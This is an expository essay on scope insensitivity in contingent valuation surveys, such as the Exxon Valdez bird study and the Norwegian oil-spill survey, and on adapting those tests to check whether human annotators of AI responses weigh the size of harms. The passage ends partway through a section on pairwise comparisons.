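# Survey design remedies for insensitivity to magnitude, applied to the annotation of AI responses

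## What insensitivity to magnitude is, in surveys and in annotation

Scope insensitivity is the finding that the value people state for a good in surveys barely changes with the quantity of the good. Economists have argued about it since the mid-1980s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that surveys about the environment were prone to it. Something similar may happen to annotators, the people who rate or compare AI responses so that developers can train AI systems on their judgements. An annotator might mark down an error that would spoil the taste of one family's tea as much as an error that would put hundreds of people in hospital. This fault is called magnitude blindness, and it means that labels do not reflect the size of the harm or benefit in a response, including how severe, likely and reversible it is and how many people it affects. Researchers have tested scope insensitivity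 on survey respondents many times, but its extension to annotators is an analogy that needs its own tests.

### The bird study

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a described change that has no market price. According to OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a typical questionnaire opens with questions about attitudes, then presents a hypothetical market that specifies what would change, who would bring the change about and how people would pay for it. Respondents state their willingness to pay (WTP), the most money they would give up for the change. The questionnaire ends with questions about characteristics such as income and age. Economists call the amount of the good offered in the scenario its "scope". WTP would be expected to rise with scope, since people who want something should usually pay more for more of it.

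The best-known case of insensitivity to magnitude came out of an oil spill. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Exxon expected a damage claim that would rest partly on contingent valuation, and it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports their main experiment in full. It concerned migrating ducks and geese that land on ponds of waste oil in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico, and drown. Respondents read about a proposed rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, at a cost that oil companies would pass on in higher prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

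One group read that the netting would save about 2,000 birds a year, another group 20,000, and another 200,000. The only other difference was whether the text described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the 8.5 million birds on the flyway. This is a split-sample design, in which each person sees only one magnitude. The researchers recruited 1,205 people in two suburban Atlanta shopping malls and kept 855 after dropping protest answers, answers without a number and extreme values.

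| Birds saved per year | Usable answers | Mean WTP | Median WTP | Mean WTP per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The last column shows the mean answer divided by the number of birds, which is about ninety times smaller in the largest version than in the smallest. The number of birds rose a hundredfold, but the mean answer rose only 10 per cent and the median did not rise. Rank tests on the raw answers found no significant difference between any two groups. Of six comparisons between modelled means, two were marginally significant at the 10 per cent level. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In a companion experiment on oil spills, people offered no more for a programme that would deal with all spills than for one that would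 deal only with small ones.

Exxon had an obvious interest in the result, and having shoppers fill in a form by themselves is not the most careful way to conduct a survey. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, pointed to outliers among the high answers. With the data trimmed by 10 per cent, he found that WTP rose by about $8.50 for each percentage point of the population saved. But even the trimmed figures do not rise steadily from version to version, and Carson conceded that anyone who accepts a quick mall survey as evidence should probably count this one as a case of insensitivity. Schkade and Payne ran the same questionnaire on 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. They reported no significant effect of scope, although the medians were $25, $30 and $50. Carson reanalysed their data with a test that used the ordering of the three versions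 and found a significant rise.

He also listed more than thirty split-sample studies, on goods from wetlands to hazardous waste, in which WTP differed significantly with scope. So the bird study shows that pretested questionnaires can produce flat answers, and it is a poor guide to how often they do. (Whether answers that rise at all rise *enough* is a separate dispute.)

### Why the answers stay flat, and what each reason calls for

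Desvousges and colleagues say that their experiment does not determine the cause of the insensitivity. This matters for choosing a remedy, because the possible explanations call for different ones.

Respondents may be putting a price on a mental image. Someone who reads about the ponds imagines a duck with oil on its feathers, feels dreadful about it and writes down a sum that matches the feeling. That image is the same whether the question is about 2,000 birds or 200,000. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, suggested something similar for oil spills, where outrage may lead people to value a minor spill as much as a major one. If they are right, printing the number in bold will not help much, since respondents already had the number. It would probably work better to ask how bad one case is before asking how many cases there are.

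A more charitable explanation is that people do take in the number but don't know whether it is large. Few shoppers in Atlanta can know if 20,000 ducks is a lot. The percentages in the questionnaire may have made this worse by turning a hundredfold range into three phrases that all sound like "not many". Boyle, another member of the team, wrote in his foreword to the monograph's second edition that shoppers in a market see the alternatives side by side, while respondents in a split-sample survey must value one quantity with nothing to compare it to. Researchers can remedy this by showing people the full range of quantities before the first answer, which is called advance disclosure, or by giving them a familiar quantity for comparison.

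Kahneman and Knetsch proposed in 1992 that respondents are buying moral satisfaction, the "warm glow" of contributing to a good cause, and that a small cause provides about as much of it as a big one. Carson objected that economists do not ordinarily question people's motives if they really would pay, and that the theory that the term "warm glow" comes from does not predict any glow from the anonymous taxes that many surveys use as the means of payment. If the explanation is right, the remedy is to turn respondents' attention away from the act of giving and towards what the money achieves or what else it could buy. But the questionnaire about the birds told respondents to consider their income, their expenses and other possible uses for the money, and their answers still did not vary with quantity. A budget reminder may lower answers that are too high overall without making them depend on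 quantity.

Answers that barely rise with magnitude may also be reasonable. The value of an extra unit often falls as the units accumulate, sometimes to zero. Carson describes a survey about raising the level of Mono Lake in California in three steps. Respondents valued the first two steps highly and the last hardly at all, because the highest water level would topple many of the mineral towers for which the lake is famous. There is nothing to remedy in a flat answer of that sort. The researcher needs to form a view beforehand of how much the answers ought to rise.

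Carson mostly blamed survey design, particularly respondents' doubts that the good would be provided. In one Kentucky study, people valued a plan to preserve all of the state's horse farms less than a plan to preserve 75 per cent of them, probably because they did not believe in the larger plan. The remedy is a clearer description and a more plausible scenario. This worked at least once, when a pilot survey on toxins in sport fish found no difference between a full and a partial information programme, but a version that was easier to understand did.

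### From respondents to annotators

All of that evidence comes from valuation surveys. The general case for applying survey methods to annotation is more recent. In 2024, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter proposed that people who collect training data should learn from survey methodology, a field with decades of experiments on how the form of a question changes the answer. In one of the old experiments, which Carson retells, 82 per cent of respondents agreed that something "should" be done to make doctors' bills easier to pay. The figure was 77 per cent when the question used "could" and 63 per cent when it used "might".

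The idea already had some support in research on annotation. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) argues, as its subtitle puts it, that training data collection methods affect model performance, and it cites both survey classics and machine learning papers. Because this claim is about collection methods in general, it is reasonable to expect that the design of an annotation task could also weaken or strengthen annotators' sensitivity to magnitude, but the claim does not establish that any of the remedies above would work on them.

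Annotation also differs from valuation in what it asks for. The most common task is the pairwise comparison, a label that says which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers gather many such labels and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Those scores then guide the training of the AI system, which shifts towards the kinds of response that score well. The usual way to fit a reward model is to assume that the chance of an annotator preferring response B to response A depends on the gap between their scores, r(B) and r(A):

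P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

A gap of zero means an even split among annotators, and a wide gap means that nearly all of them choose B.

In an invented example, the operator of a water supply asks an AI system for the safe limit for chlorine in drinking water. Response A is clear and friendly but gives a wrong limit, while Response B is curt but correct. Depending on how wrong the limit is, an operator who follows A will cause anything from a bad taste to hospital admissions. If we assume for illustration that the worst version of the error puts one user in a hundred in hospital, the expected number of admissions is 0.04 for a supply serving 4 people, 4 for one serving 400, and 400 for one serving 40,000.

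An annotator here weighs a pleasant manner against a correct number, whereas the people in the malls valued only one thing. If annotators were insensitive to magnitude, they would choose the pleasant response over the correct one equally often whether 4 or 40,000 people drink the water. Consistent votes for B would not show whether annotators are sensitive to magnitude, because B is the better answer in every version.

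### Three places where magnitude gets lost

The annotator may not notice the magnitude. The prompt may omit how many people the supply serves, or the annotator may be unable to tell that the limit is wrong, or may read "40,000" and disregard it. Explanations from the survey literature may also apply, though for annotators each is still conjecture. An annotator may react to the image of one sick child, whatever the size of the population. An annotator might also approve of a response that sounds caring, which would be the counterpart of warm glow in surveys. Or an annotator may doubt that any real operator would act on the answer.

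Even when an annotator notices a difference in magnitude, the answer format may be unable to record it. Suppose the annotator thinks B is slightly better for the household of four and vastly better for the town. If the only choices are "A" and "B", both opinions enter the data as the same label. Respondents to the bird survey could write any dollar amount, so any insensitivity there arose before they wrote their answers. Format can still matter a good deal in valuation surveys. In the oil-spill experiment, Desvousges and colleagues offered some respondents a fixed price to accept or refuse, and 34 per cent of those who saw a price of $1,000 accepted it. Among respondents who named their own figure, only 3 per cent wrote $1,000 or more.

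Training may discard information about magnitude that the annotator noticed and the format recorded. Developers might collect ratings of how much better B is and then reduce them to bare preferences before they fit the reward model. With bare preferences, the formula above has no term for stakes. If 19 out of 20 annotators choose B for both the household and the town (invented figures), the best-fitting gap in score is the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9, in both cases, because the gap measures how far annotators agree, regardless of how much is at stake.

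An auditor can look for the loss in that order. If annotators, when asked, describe the two chlorine errors as equally bad, the problem is in what they notice or how they judge it. If they describe the errors differently but the stored labels match, the problem is the format. If the labels differ but the reward scores do not, the problem is in training. Where the loss occurs affects how much a reminder about stakes can help. In a two-button task, a reminder can move votes from A to B among annotators who had preferred A for its friendly tone. Once everyone votes for B, it can't change the labels further, and the data still don't distinguish the household case from the town case.

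## Deciding how strongly ratings should rise with magnitude

Suppose an auditor shows annotators two versions of the chlorine example. The mean harm rating for the wrong answer is 60 out of 100 when the water supply serves 4 people and 70 when it serves 40,000 (invented figures). The developer can claim that the annotators noticed the difference, because the rating rose. A critic can reply that ten points is too small a rise for ten thousand times as many people. Both read the data correctly, but they disagree about how much the rating should have risen, and nobody wrote that down before the test. Once the results are known, it is easy to find a standard that they meet, or to justify ratings that did not rise at all. Economists have long had the same dispute about survey answers.

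### Three standards

The weakest standard, used in most scope tests, requires only a statistically significant increase in ratings. But significance depends on the number of annotators, so a developer could pass the test by hiring more of them. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the mean rises by 2, the difference is well within chance with 100 annotators per version (z is about 0.7) but significant with 1,000 (z is about 2.2).

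A stricter standard, adequacy, requires the increase to be large enough to be plausible given what changed between the versions, and someone has to decide how large that is. Proportionality, the strictest of the three standards, requires a hundredfold increase in quantity to produce a hundredfold increase in value.

Economists compare such standards by means of scope elasticity, the percentage change in stated value for a one per cent change in quantity. If the two versions have quantities Q1 and Q2 and mean values V1 and V2, then

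scope elasticity = ln(V2/V1) / ln(Q2/Q1)

Elasticity is 1 when answers rise in proportion to magnitude and 0 when they stay the same. In the bird study, mean willingness to pay rose from $80 for 2,000 birds to $88 for 200,000, so the elasticity is ln(1.1)/ln(100), or about 0.02. The table shows what the mean for 200,000 birds would have been at other elasticities. Some economists have proposed 0.2 and 0.5 as thresholds for adequacy.

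| Scope elasticity | Mean WTP for 200,000 birds |
|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | $80 |
| 0.02 (observed) | $88 |
| 0.2 | $201 |
| 0.5 | $800 |
| 1 (proportional) | $8,000 |

Few households would pay $8,000 a year to keep ducks out of oil ponds, so proportionality is the wrong standard for that survey, though it is nearly right for some other goods.

### Where theory predicts proportional answers

The best example is a small reduction in the risk of death. In the standard model, people weigh each outcome by its probability. If p is the chance of dying this year, then

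expected utility = (1 − p) × U(alive) + p × U(dead)

where U stands for how good each outcome is for the person, given their wealth. Since p enters only as a multiplier, cutting the risk from 4 in 100,000 to 3 removes as much expected loss as cutting it from 3 to 2. Money doesn't behave so neatly, because each extra dollar paid hurts a little more than the one before. But the payment for a small reduction is too small a share of most people's wealth for this to matter much. WTP is therefore close to v × Δp, where Δp is the reduction in risk and v is the rate at which the person trades money for risk. If v were $5 million, to take an invented figure, a person would pay about $50 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 and slightly less than $100 for a reduction of 2 in 100,000. The elasticity is just under 1. Real answers usually rise by less than this, and economists have good grounds for treating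 the shortfall as a fault in the answers.

Public goods in general have no such multiplier. How much people value birds or hectares depends on their tastes, and the value of each additional unit can fall at any rate. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, mention a survey on giant panda habitat in which respondents would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an additional hectare once there were 200. They also cite a proof by Amiran and Hagen that people with orthodox preferences can show arbitrarily little sensitivity to scope. For a public good, then, theory implies only that the elasticity is between 0 and 1.

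Annotation of harm is arguably closer to the mortality case. The 200th hectare may add little to the value a respondent gets from knowing that pandas exist, but the 400th person in hospital is as ill as the first. Annotators also aren't spending their own money, so their incomes don't limit their answers. This argument assumes that each victim counts equally, an ethical view that a developer could reject. A developer who accepts it can't use diminishing value to justify labels that stay flat as the number of victims grows.

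### Why the formula fails on a 0–100 harm rating

Scope elasticity is calculated from ratios, which are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero and equal units. Dollar amounts have both, but a harm rating from 0 to 100 may lack one or both.

The elasticity depends on where zero falls on the rating scale. Suppose annotators give a mean rating of 60 when 4 people go to hospital and 80 when 400 do (again invented). The elasticity is ln(80/60)/ln(100), or about 0.06. If the same scale were labelled from −50 to 50 instead of 0 to 100, the same judgements would become 10 and 30, and the elasticity would rise to about 0.24.

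Unequal units can distort the elasticity just as much. Some annotators may use the scale so that every 20 points stands for a tenfold increase in harm. Anyone who did this perfectly would move from 40 to 80 when the harm grew a hundredfold, and would get an elasticity of 0.15 even though their response was really proportional. The top of the scale also causes a problem, because a rating that starts at 60 cannot double.

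The quantity also needs a true zero and equal units. Numbers of people and probabilities have both, but a burn is not three times as severe as a rash in any obvious sense until somebody assigns numbers to severity. With only 0–100 ratings, an auditor can check whether the ratings rise in the right order, but testing for proportionality requires an answer in countable units, such as the number of hospital admissions that the annotator would consider equally bad.

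### The dispute over "adequate"

The idea of adequacy came out of oil spill law. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the government to issue rules for assessing damage from spills, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened a panel on whether contingent valuation was suitable for this. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the problems that would make a survey's findings unreliable. Many researchers responded with significance tests. In a 1994 addendum, quoted by Lopes and Kipperberg, the panel complained that a purely statistical definition of sensitivity "depends (foolishly) on the sample size". It was concerned about estimates that are "implausibly unresponsive" to scope, which leaves open how much response is plausible.

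William Desvousges, who had led the bird study, returned to the question twenty years later in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012). He and his colleagues found that in the vast majority of studies nobody could tell whether the response was large enough. They thought it was possible to tell in three studies, and that the response was too small in all three. One of these was an expensive survey about water pollution in Oklahoma, led by David Chapman, which had passed the usual significance test. They argued that neither diminishing value nor substitution between goods could explain how small its response was.

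They recommended wider use of the adding-up test. Researchers ask some people to value a whole programme and others to value its successive parts, telling them each time that the earlier parts are already in place. The values of the parts should sum to the value of the whole. If the whole is worth $100 and the first half $70, the second half should be worth $30 to people who already have the first (invented figures). If they value it at $65 instead, the answers fail the test. Researchers don't have to guess how quickly value diminishes, because the answers about later parts already reflect it, but the extra versions of the survey add to its cost.

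Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that Desvousges and his co-authors had misread the scenarios in the Oklahoma survey. They said that correcting this mistake placed their own study with the majority, for which the criteria are inconclusive. They were defending that study and did not offer a general figure for adequacy.

Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies that used split samples. After weighting for shared data, they counted 54 per cent as failures. The failure rate rose from 49 per cent for 1987–2001 to 59 per cent for 2001–2016, even as survey methods developed. They could calculate elasticities for 21 studies. Twelve were below 0.2, including nine below 0.10, and only three were above 0.5. They thought this suggests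 that warm glow is an important part of what people say they would pay.

John Whitehead, an economist at Appalachian State University, has been a persistent critic of this line of work. *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) proposed scope elasticity as a more practical measure of economic significance than the adding-up test. His simulations suggested a likely range for this elasticity, and estimates from several surveys fell within it. His *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (Whitehead, 2024) criticizes the count by Burrows and colleagues for leaving out within-subject tests and for grading as a failure one study whose abstract reports a pass. He also saw no objective justification for thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5.

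Desvousges, Mathews and Train objected in *Reply to Whitehead* (2020) that scope elasticity only moves the problem, because researchers now have to ask whether the elasticity is large enough instead of whether the response is. They also listed mistakes in Whitehead's reanalysis of their adding-up data. For one model, he had added the medians for the separate parts and got $359, but they put the median of the summed values at $4,904. Whitehead answered in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024) that he had made one mistake and that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged.

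Each side seems right about the other's weak point. Elasticity is a unit of measurement and doesn't determine what the target should be. But the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 don't come from theory, which allows anything from 0 to 1 for these goods. Both sides also have ties that could raise suspicions of bias. BP paid for the book in which Burrows and colleagues published their review, and Whitehead discloses that he worked for the State of Florida on a study to support litigation against BP. An auditor who chooses a threshold after seeing the ratings could likewise be suspected of choosing it to get a preferred result.

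A more radical position is that the scope test should not decide validity at all. For *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001) interviewed 617 people twice about four issues in northern Wisconsin. On average, people would pay $107 to maintain water quality in one chain of lakes and $260 for all the lakes in two counties. But they would pay $42 for a population of 300 wolves and $40 for 800, and they offered more to protect biodiversity in their own two counties ($173) than in all of northern Wisconsin ($125).

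Follow-up interviews showed that some of these people had reasons for their answers. One respondent who offered $500 for 300 wolves and only $100 for 800 expected that so many wolves would turn the public against them. Another offered $30 for 300 wolves and $75 for 800, which would pass a scope test, but admitted to knowing very little about wolves. Heberlein and colleagues concluded that passing a scope test is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid answers. Their examples are strongest where the larger quantity is in effect a different good, and do less to justify rating 4 and 400 hospital admissions alike. But the warning does apply to test items. A water supply for 40,000 people probably has engineers who would catch a wrong chlorine limit, and an annotator who thinks of this has a sensible reason to raise the rating by less.

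### Four oil spills in Norway

Lopes and Kipperberg tested how much such beliefs matter. In 2013 they surveyed 1,400 members of a Norwegian web panel about oil spills in the Arctic Lofoten Archipelago. Each person read about one small, medium, large or very large spill. A map and a table showed the damage, including dead birds and seals and the length of soiled shoreline, which ranged from 5 km for the small spill to 400 km for the very large one. Respondents also read that a ship accident would certainly cause the spill within ten years unless the authorities took new measures. They then voted for or against an annual tax increase of NOK 100 to NOK 2,500 to prevent it.

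The researchers dropped about a quarter of the sample because of the reasons people gave for their votes, and counted hesitant yes votes as no. Estimated willingness to pay rose with each increase in spill size, from NOK 1,086 to NOK 1,869. The difference between the small and the very large spill was significant, but a test across all four sizes found no significant difference (p = 0.14).

Respondents had not believed the text. When asked how likely each spill was, they put the small one at 54 per cent on average and the very large one at 27 per cent. Lopes and Kipperberg therefore estimated what people would have paid if they had thought all four spills equally likely.

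| Spill | Perceived probability | WTP, baseline (NOK) | WTP at equal probabilities (NOK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54% | 1,086 | 1,020 |
| Medium | 43% | 1,418 | 1,225 |
| Large | 33% | 1,639 | 2,015 |
| Very large | 27% | 1,869 | 2,394 |

The correction made the response noticeably steeper, and the p value for all four sizes fell to 0.09. Disbelief had hidden some of the sensitivity, but far from all of it. The respondents' doubts reduce the contrast between the smallest and largest spill, in expected kilometres of soiled coast, from eightyfold to fortyfold, which is still large.

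The researchers replaced the four size categories with the logarithm of kilometres soiled, so that each extra kilometre counted for less than the one before. The WTP estimates hardly changed. With this curve, the increase across all four sizes was easier to detect (the p value fell to 0.07) but no larger (the elasticity stayed the same).

Whether WTP rose enough with the size of the spill depends on how elasticity is calculated. Lopes and Kipperberg consider an elasticity of 0.2 adequate and report 0.27. They use an arc formula, which divides each change by the average of the two values instead of taking logarithms. The logarithmic formula gives 0.12 on the same figures. With equal probabilities, the arc formula gives 0.41 and the logarithmic formula 0.19, so in both cases the choice of formula decides whether the survey meets the 0.2 threshold. The arc formula is itself rather insensitive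 to scope over wide ranges. If the very large spill had soiled 4,000 km and the answers had been the same, the arc elasticity would still be 0.27, while the logarithmic one would fall to 0.08. The statistical method also matters. An estimate that assumed no particular distribution of WTP gave an arc elasticity of only 0.08.

Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that Norwegians see Lofoten as exceptional, so any serious spill would spoil it and the size of the spill hardly matters. This may well be true, but they offered the explanation after seeing the answers, and nobody had committed beforehand to a figure that would count against it.

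### A target sheet for annotation

A developer can make that commitment before collecting any labels by filling in a target sheet. For each dimension of magnitude, the developer writes down whether the label should rise with it, in what proportion, and who decided this. The idea comes from the valuation dispute, and none of the studies above tried it on annotators.

The example below is for the wrong answer about chlorine, and all its figures are invented. The label is the number of hospital admissions the annotator would consider equally bad. The "policy lead" is the person at the developer responsible for the content of the annotation guidelines.

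| Dimension | Change in the chlorine example | Should the label rise? | In what proportion? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Each affected user notices a bad taste, or needs hospital treatment | Yes | 1,000 times: one admission counts as much as 1,000 people with bad-tasting water | Policy lead, advised by a doctor |
| Number affected | The supply serves 400 people, or 40,000 | Yes | 100 times (elasticity 1, minimum 0.8) | Policy lead |
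| Probability | The chance that the operator acts on the wrong limit is 1%, or 10% | Yes | 10 times (elasticity 1, minimum 0.8) | Policy lead sets the proportion; a water engineer estimates the chances |
| Reversibility | Patients recover within days, or have lasting injuries | Yes | 10 times | Policy lead, advised by a doctor |

The proportions for severity and reversibility are purely matters of judgement. Survey theory can't be used to work out how many bad tastes equal one hospital admission, so the sheet needs to name someone who will defend the number. The two rows can also count the same harm twice. If the doctor has already given "hospital treatment" a higher severity because it sometimes leaves lasting injuries, the reversibility row should not multiply the harm again.

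The proportions for number and probability follow from the developer's decisions to count every person equally and to judge a response by its expected harm. Under those decisions, a 1 per cent chance of 400 admissions is exactly as bad as 4 certain admissions. A policy lead who thinks the 1 per cent chance of 400 is worse should set the elasticity for number above 1. Either choice is defensible, but the developer should tell annotators which one it made.

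The minimum elasticity of 0.8 makes the target testable. It requires the label to rise about fortyfold when the number of users rises a hundredfold. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator acts on the wrong limit and that doing so, as before, puts one user in a hundred in hospital. Expected admissions are then 0.4 for the supply of 400 people and 40 for the supply of 40,000. If annotators' mean estimates were 2 and 20, the elasticity would be ln(10)/ln(100), or 0.5. The labels would fall short, even though a tenfold rise would pass any ordinary significance test. The estimate for the small supply would also be too high, but that is an error of level, which this test does not measure and the auditor should record separately.

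The minimum is below 1 partly because of what happened in Lofoten. If annotators believe that the operator of the large supply is half as likely to act on the wrong limit, the expected harm rises only fiftyfold, and a perfectly sensitive annotator would show an elasticity of 0.85. The auditor should state that probability in the item and ask annotators afterwards what they believed it was.

For a 0–100 harm rating, the developer can keep the rows but has to replace every proportion with "higher". For a pairwise comparison, the target is which response annotators should prefer, and in the chlorine example this should be the same in every version.

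## Testing annotators with split-sample and within-subject designs

A target sheet specifies how much labels should rise with magnitude. To measure how much they actually rise, an auditor has to give annotators items that are identical except for the magnitude. The auditor can show each annotator one magnitude (a split-sample design, as in the bird study) or several (a within-subject design). Valuation researchers have used both designs for decades, but the two often give different answers to the same question, so an auditor who runs only one can easily misread the result.

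### Running the test

The auditor starts by writing two versions of an item that are identical except for one number. In the chlorine example, the prompt might say that the supply serves 400 people in one version and 40,000 in the other. Annotators may imagine other differences, such as engineers in the larger town, so both versions should state the same chance that the operator acts on the answer.

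A computer then assigns the versions at random, because if the day shift gets the small supply and the night shift gets the large one, any difference between the shifts will look like an effect of magnitude. Instructions, interface and pay should match ordinary work, and the test items should be scattered among real ones, because annotators who know that the test is about magnitude will watch for it.

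In a split-sample test, each annotator sees only one version of each item but can judge many items. Someone who gets the small version of the water item can get the large version of an item about drug doses. Every annotator then contributes labels to both arms of the test (the small versions and the large versions), so lenient annotators aren't concentrated in one arm. In a within-subject test, each annotator sees both versions of an item in random order.

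The auditor then compares the mean labels and reports the difference with its margin of error. Suppose the mean harm rating is 60 when 400 people are affected and 66 when 40,000 are, with 100 annotators in each arm and a standard deviation of 25. The difference is 6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1 to 13. The rise is not statistically significant, but the auditor can't conclude that annotators are blind to magnitude, because the data are also compatible with a rise of 13 points.

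### Why within-subject tests find more sensitivity

Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, report that surveys routinely pass within-subject tests. Researchers consider these tests weaker because respondents who see both goods can easily spot the difference. Carson and Czajkowski report that most split-sample tests also find some sensitivity, and that the failures cluster in a few areas. One is small probabilities of harm, which many people also handle badly in financial and insurance decisions. If annotators are similar, an auditor should expect more failures on the probability row of the target sheet than on the row for number affected.

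Annotators may show extra sensitivity in a within-subject test because the comparison helps them to judge. Carson and Czajkowski point out, as Boyle did about the bird study, that shoppers usually see goods side by side. A more sceptical explanation is that annotators want to look consistent. An annotator who has given 60 to the supply of 400 notices that the next item is the same with a bigger number, realises that a higher rating is expected, and writes 75. In that case, the 60 may have been arbitrary, and the 15-point increase shows only that the annotator knows which number is larger.

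If split-sample groups give similar ratings to different magnitudes on a 0–100 scale, the annotators may still have noticed the difference. One may use 60 to mean "bad, for a small supply" while another uses it to mean "bad, for a town". Asking for an answer in countable units, such as equivalent hospital admissions, largely avoids this ambiguity.

For a developer, the split-sample result usually matters more, because in ordinary work an annotator sees a prompt once, with one magnitude. If annotators respond to magnitude only when they see both versions, the labels used to train the reward model will still not reflect it. Passing only the within-subject test suggests that annotators can tell the magnitudes apart, so changing how the task presents quantities is more promising than replacing the annotators.

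### The mixed design

An auditor can run both tests on one group of annotators. Half of them judge the small version first and the large one later, and the other half do the reverse. The first answers provide a split-sample test, because nobody has yet seen a second version. Comparing each annotator's two answers then provides a within-subject test.

Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, used this arrangement with 200 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. Each student said how much they would pay for two reductions in the risk of dying in a bus accident, 4 in 100,000 and 6 in 100,000. Half answered about the smaller reduction first. To make the risks easier to picture, the researchers blacked out squares on graph paper with 10,000 squares. The researchers warned that students might try to make their second answer consistent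 with their first, so the second might not reflect what they really wanted.

An invented example shows how to read the results of a mixed design for annotators. The figures are mean harm ratings.

| Group | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Small version first | 400 people: 62 | 40,000 people: 80 |
| Large version first | 40,000 people: 65 | 400 people: 45 |

Ratings of the first items differ by only 3 points (65 against 62), but within each group, ratings of the two versions differ by 18 or 20 points. An auditor who reported only the average within-subject difference of 19 points would greatly overstate how sensitive these annotators are to magnitude in ordinary labeling work.

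The mixed design shows the gap between the two tests, but not whether it comes from better judgement or a wish to look consistent. Adding a pair of items that differ in an irrelevant number, such as the year the waterworks opened, could help separate these explanations. If annotators change their ratings there too, some of them are probably reacting to the mere presence of a difference. Neither of these valuation papers tested this suggestion.

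Andersson and Svensson mainly wanted to know who gives insensitive answers. Before the valuation questions, students had five minutes to solve 17 problems on probability, logic and arithmetic. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 kronor together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and students had to find the price of the ball. About 90 per cent got it wrong, and almost all of those answered 10 kronor instead of 5. Students with higher scores gave valuations that were closer to proportional. This supports the idea that some insensitivity comes from difficulty with numbers, and annotators might have the same difficulty.

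A quick quiz may not screen out the insensitive annotators. Andersson and Svensson describe an earlier experiment by Hammitt and Graham, who gave separate samples risk reductions that differed tenfold. Keeping only the people who had correctly answered a question about probability did not change the result. However, people who were more confident in their valuations came closer to what theory predicts. Andersson and Svensson asked their own students after each valuation whether they were definitely sure, probably sure or unsure. Adding the same question to an annotation task would take little time, and the auditor could check whether confident annotators respond more to magnitude.

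### What a pass or a failure settles

Economists have not agreed on how much weight a scope test deserves. The most broadly based advice is *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017), which covers contingent valuation and related surveys and aims to replace the NOAA panel's 1993 guidelines. It recommends that every study include a core set of validity tests. Scope tests of either kind can be an important part of that set, but researchers must allow for cases where people have valid reasons not to respond to scope. They should judge validity by the weight of all the evidence and never by a single test.

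This is sensible, but it allows people to make excuses after a failure, so an auditor of annotations should list the acceptable reasons on the target sheet beforehand. If the sheet specifies that labels should rise with the number of people affected, and the item states the chance that the operator acts on the answer, "annotators assumed the town had engineers" no longer excuses a failure.

Johnston and colleagues add that a survey's validity can be judged only from the sample as a whole, not from individual responses. Similarly, a within-subject test is much more useful for judging an annotation protocol than for judging the people who follow it. The test produces a difference for each person, but an annotator could easily show no difference on one pair of items by chance, so that result would be weak grounds for a manager to dismiss them.

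Whether a survey passes a split-sample test can depend on the statistical method. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) reconstructed data from 51 studies that used a single binary choice, in which each respondent sees one price and says yes or no. Sixteen of the studies allowed split-sample tests where theory predicts which group should pay more. They reran 52 such tests using six methods of estimating willingness to pay. Only nine of the tests were about scope in the strict sense. Another 17 compared health risks of different sizes, and 12 of those came from a single study.

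Two of the estimation methods work directly from the share of people who say yes at each price. With these, 60 and 73 per cent of the tests showed a significant difference at the 90 per cent confidence level. The other four fit a curve or a straight line to the answers, and with these only 26 to 38 per cent of the tests showed a significant difference. With one common curve-based estimate, the truncated mean, five of the nine scope tests failed. So the same answers could pass or fail a scope test depending on the estimator.

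Whitehead and colleagues then reanalyzed the 33 tests that had failed on the truncated mean, using a more lenient method. They assumed that both groups react equally strongly to price, instead of fitting a separate curve to each group. Fifteen of the differences became significant, but in nine of those cases the assumption was inconsistent with the data. They do not regard their results as a verdict on whether contingent valuation is valid, and they advise against relying on any one estimator.

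Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no answer carries little information. The average data set had 433 respondents, but spread over about seven prices, that left only about 70 people at each. Pairwise comparisons have the same weakness. An auditor should therefore choose the analysis before collecting labels and report whether a reasonable alternative changes the conclusion. Asking each person for several choices may also help. Whitehead and colleagues mention a survey about protecting forests from an insect pest, in which a single question failed scope tests but a series passed because the estimates were more precise.

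### Pairs in which the preferred response should switch

Unlike surveys about prices, pairwise comparisons can have the same right answer at every magnitude. In the original chlorine pair, the curt but correct response is better in every version, so the label should not change, and neither design can show whether annotators noticed the magnitude.

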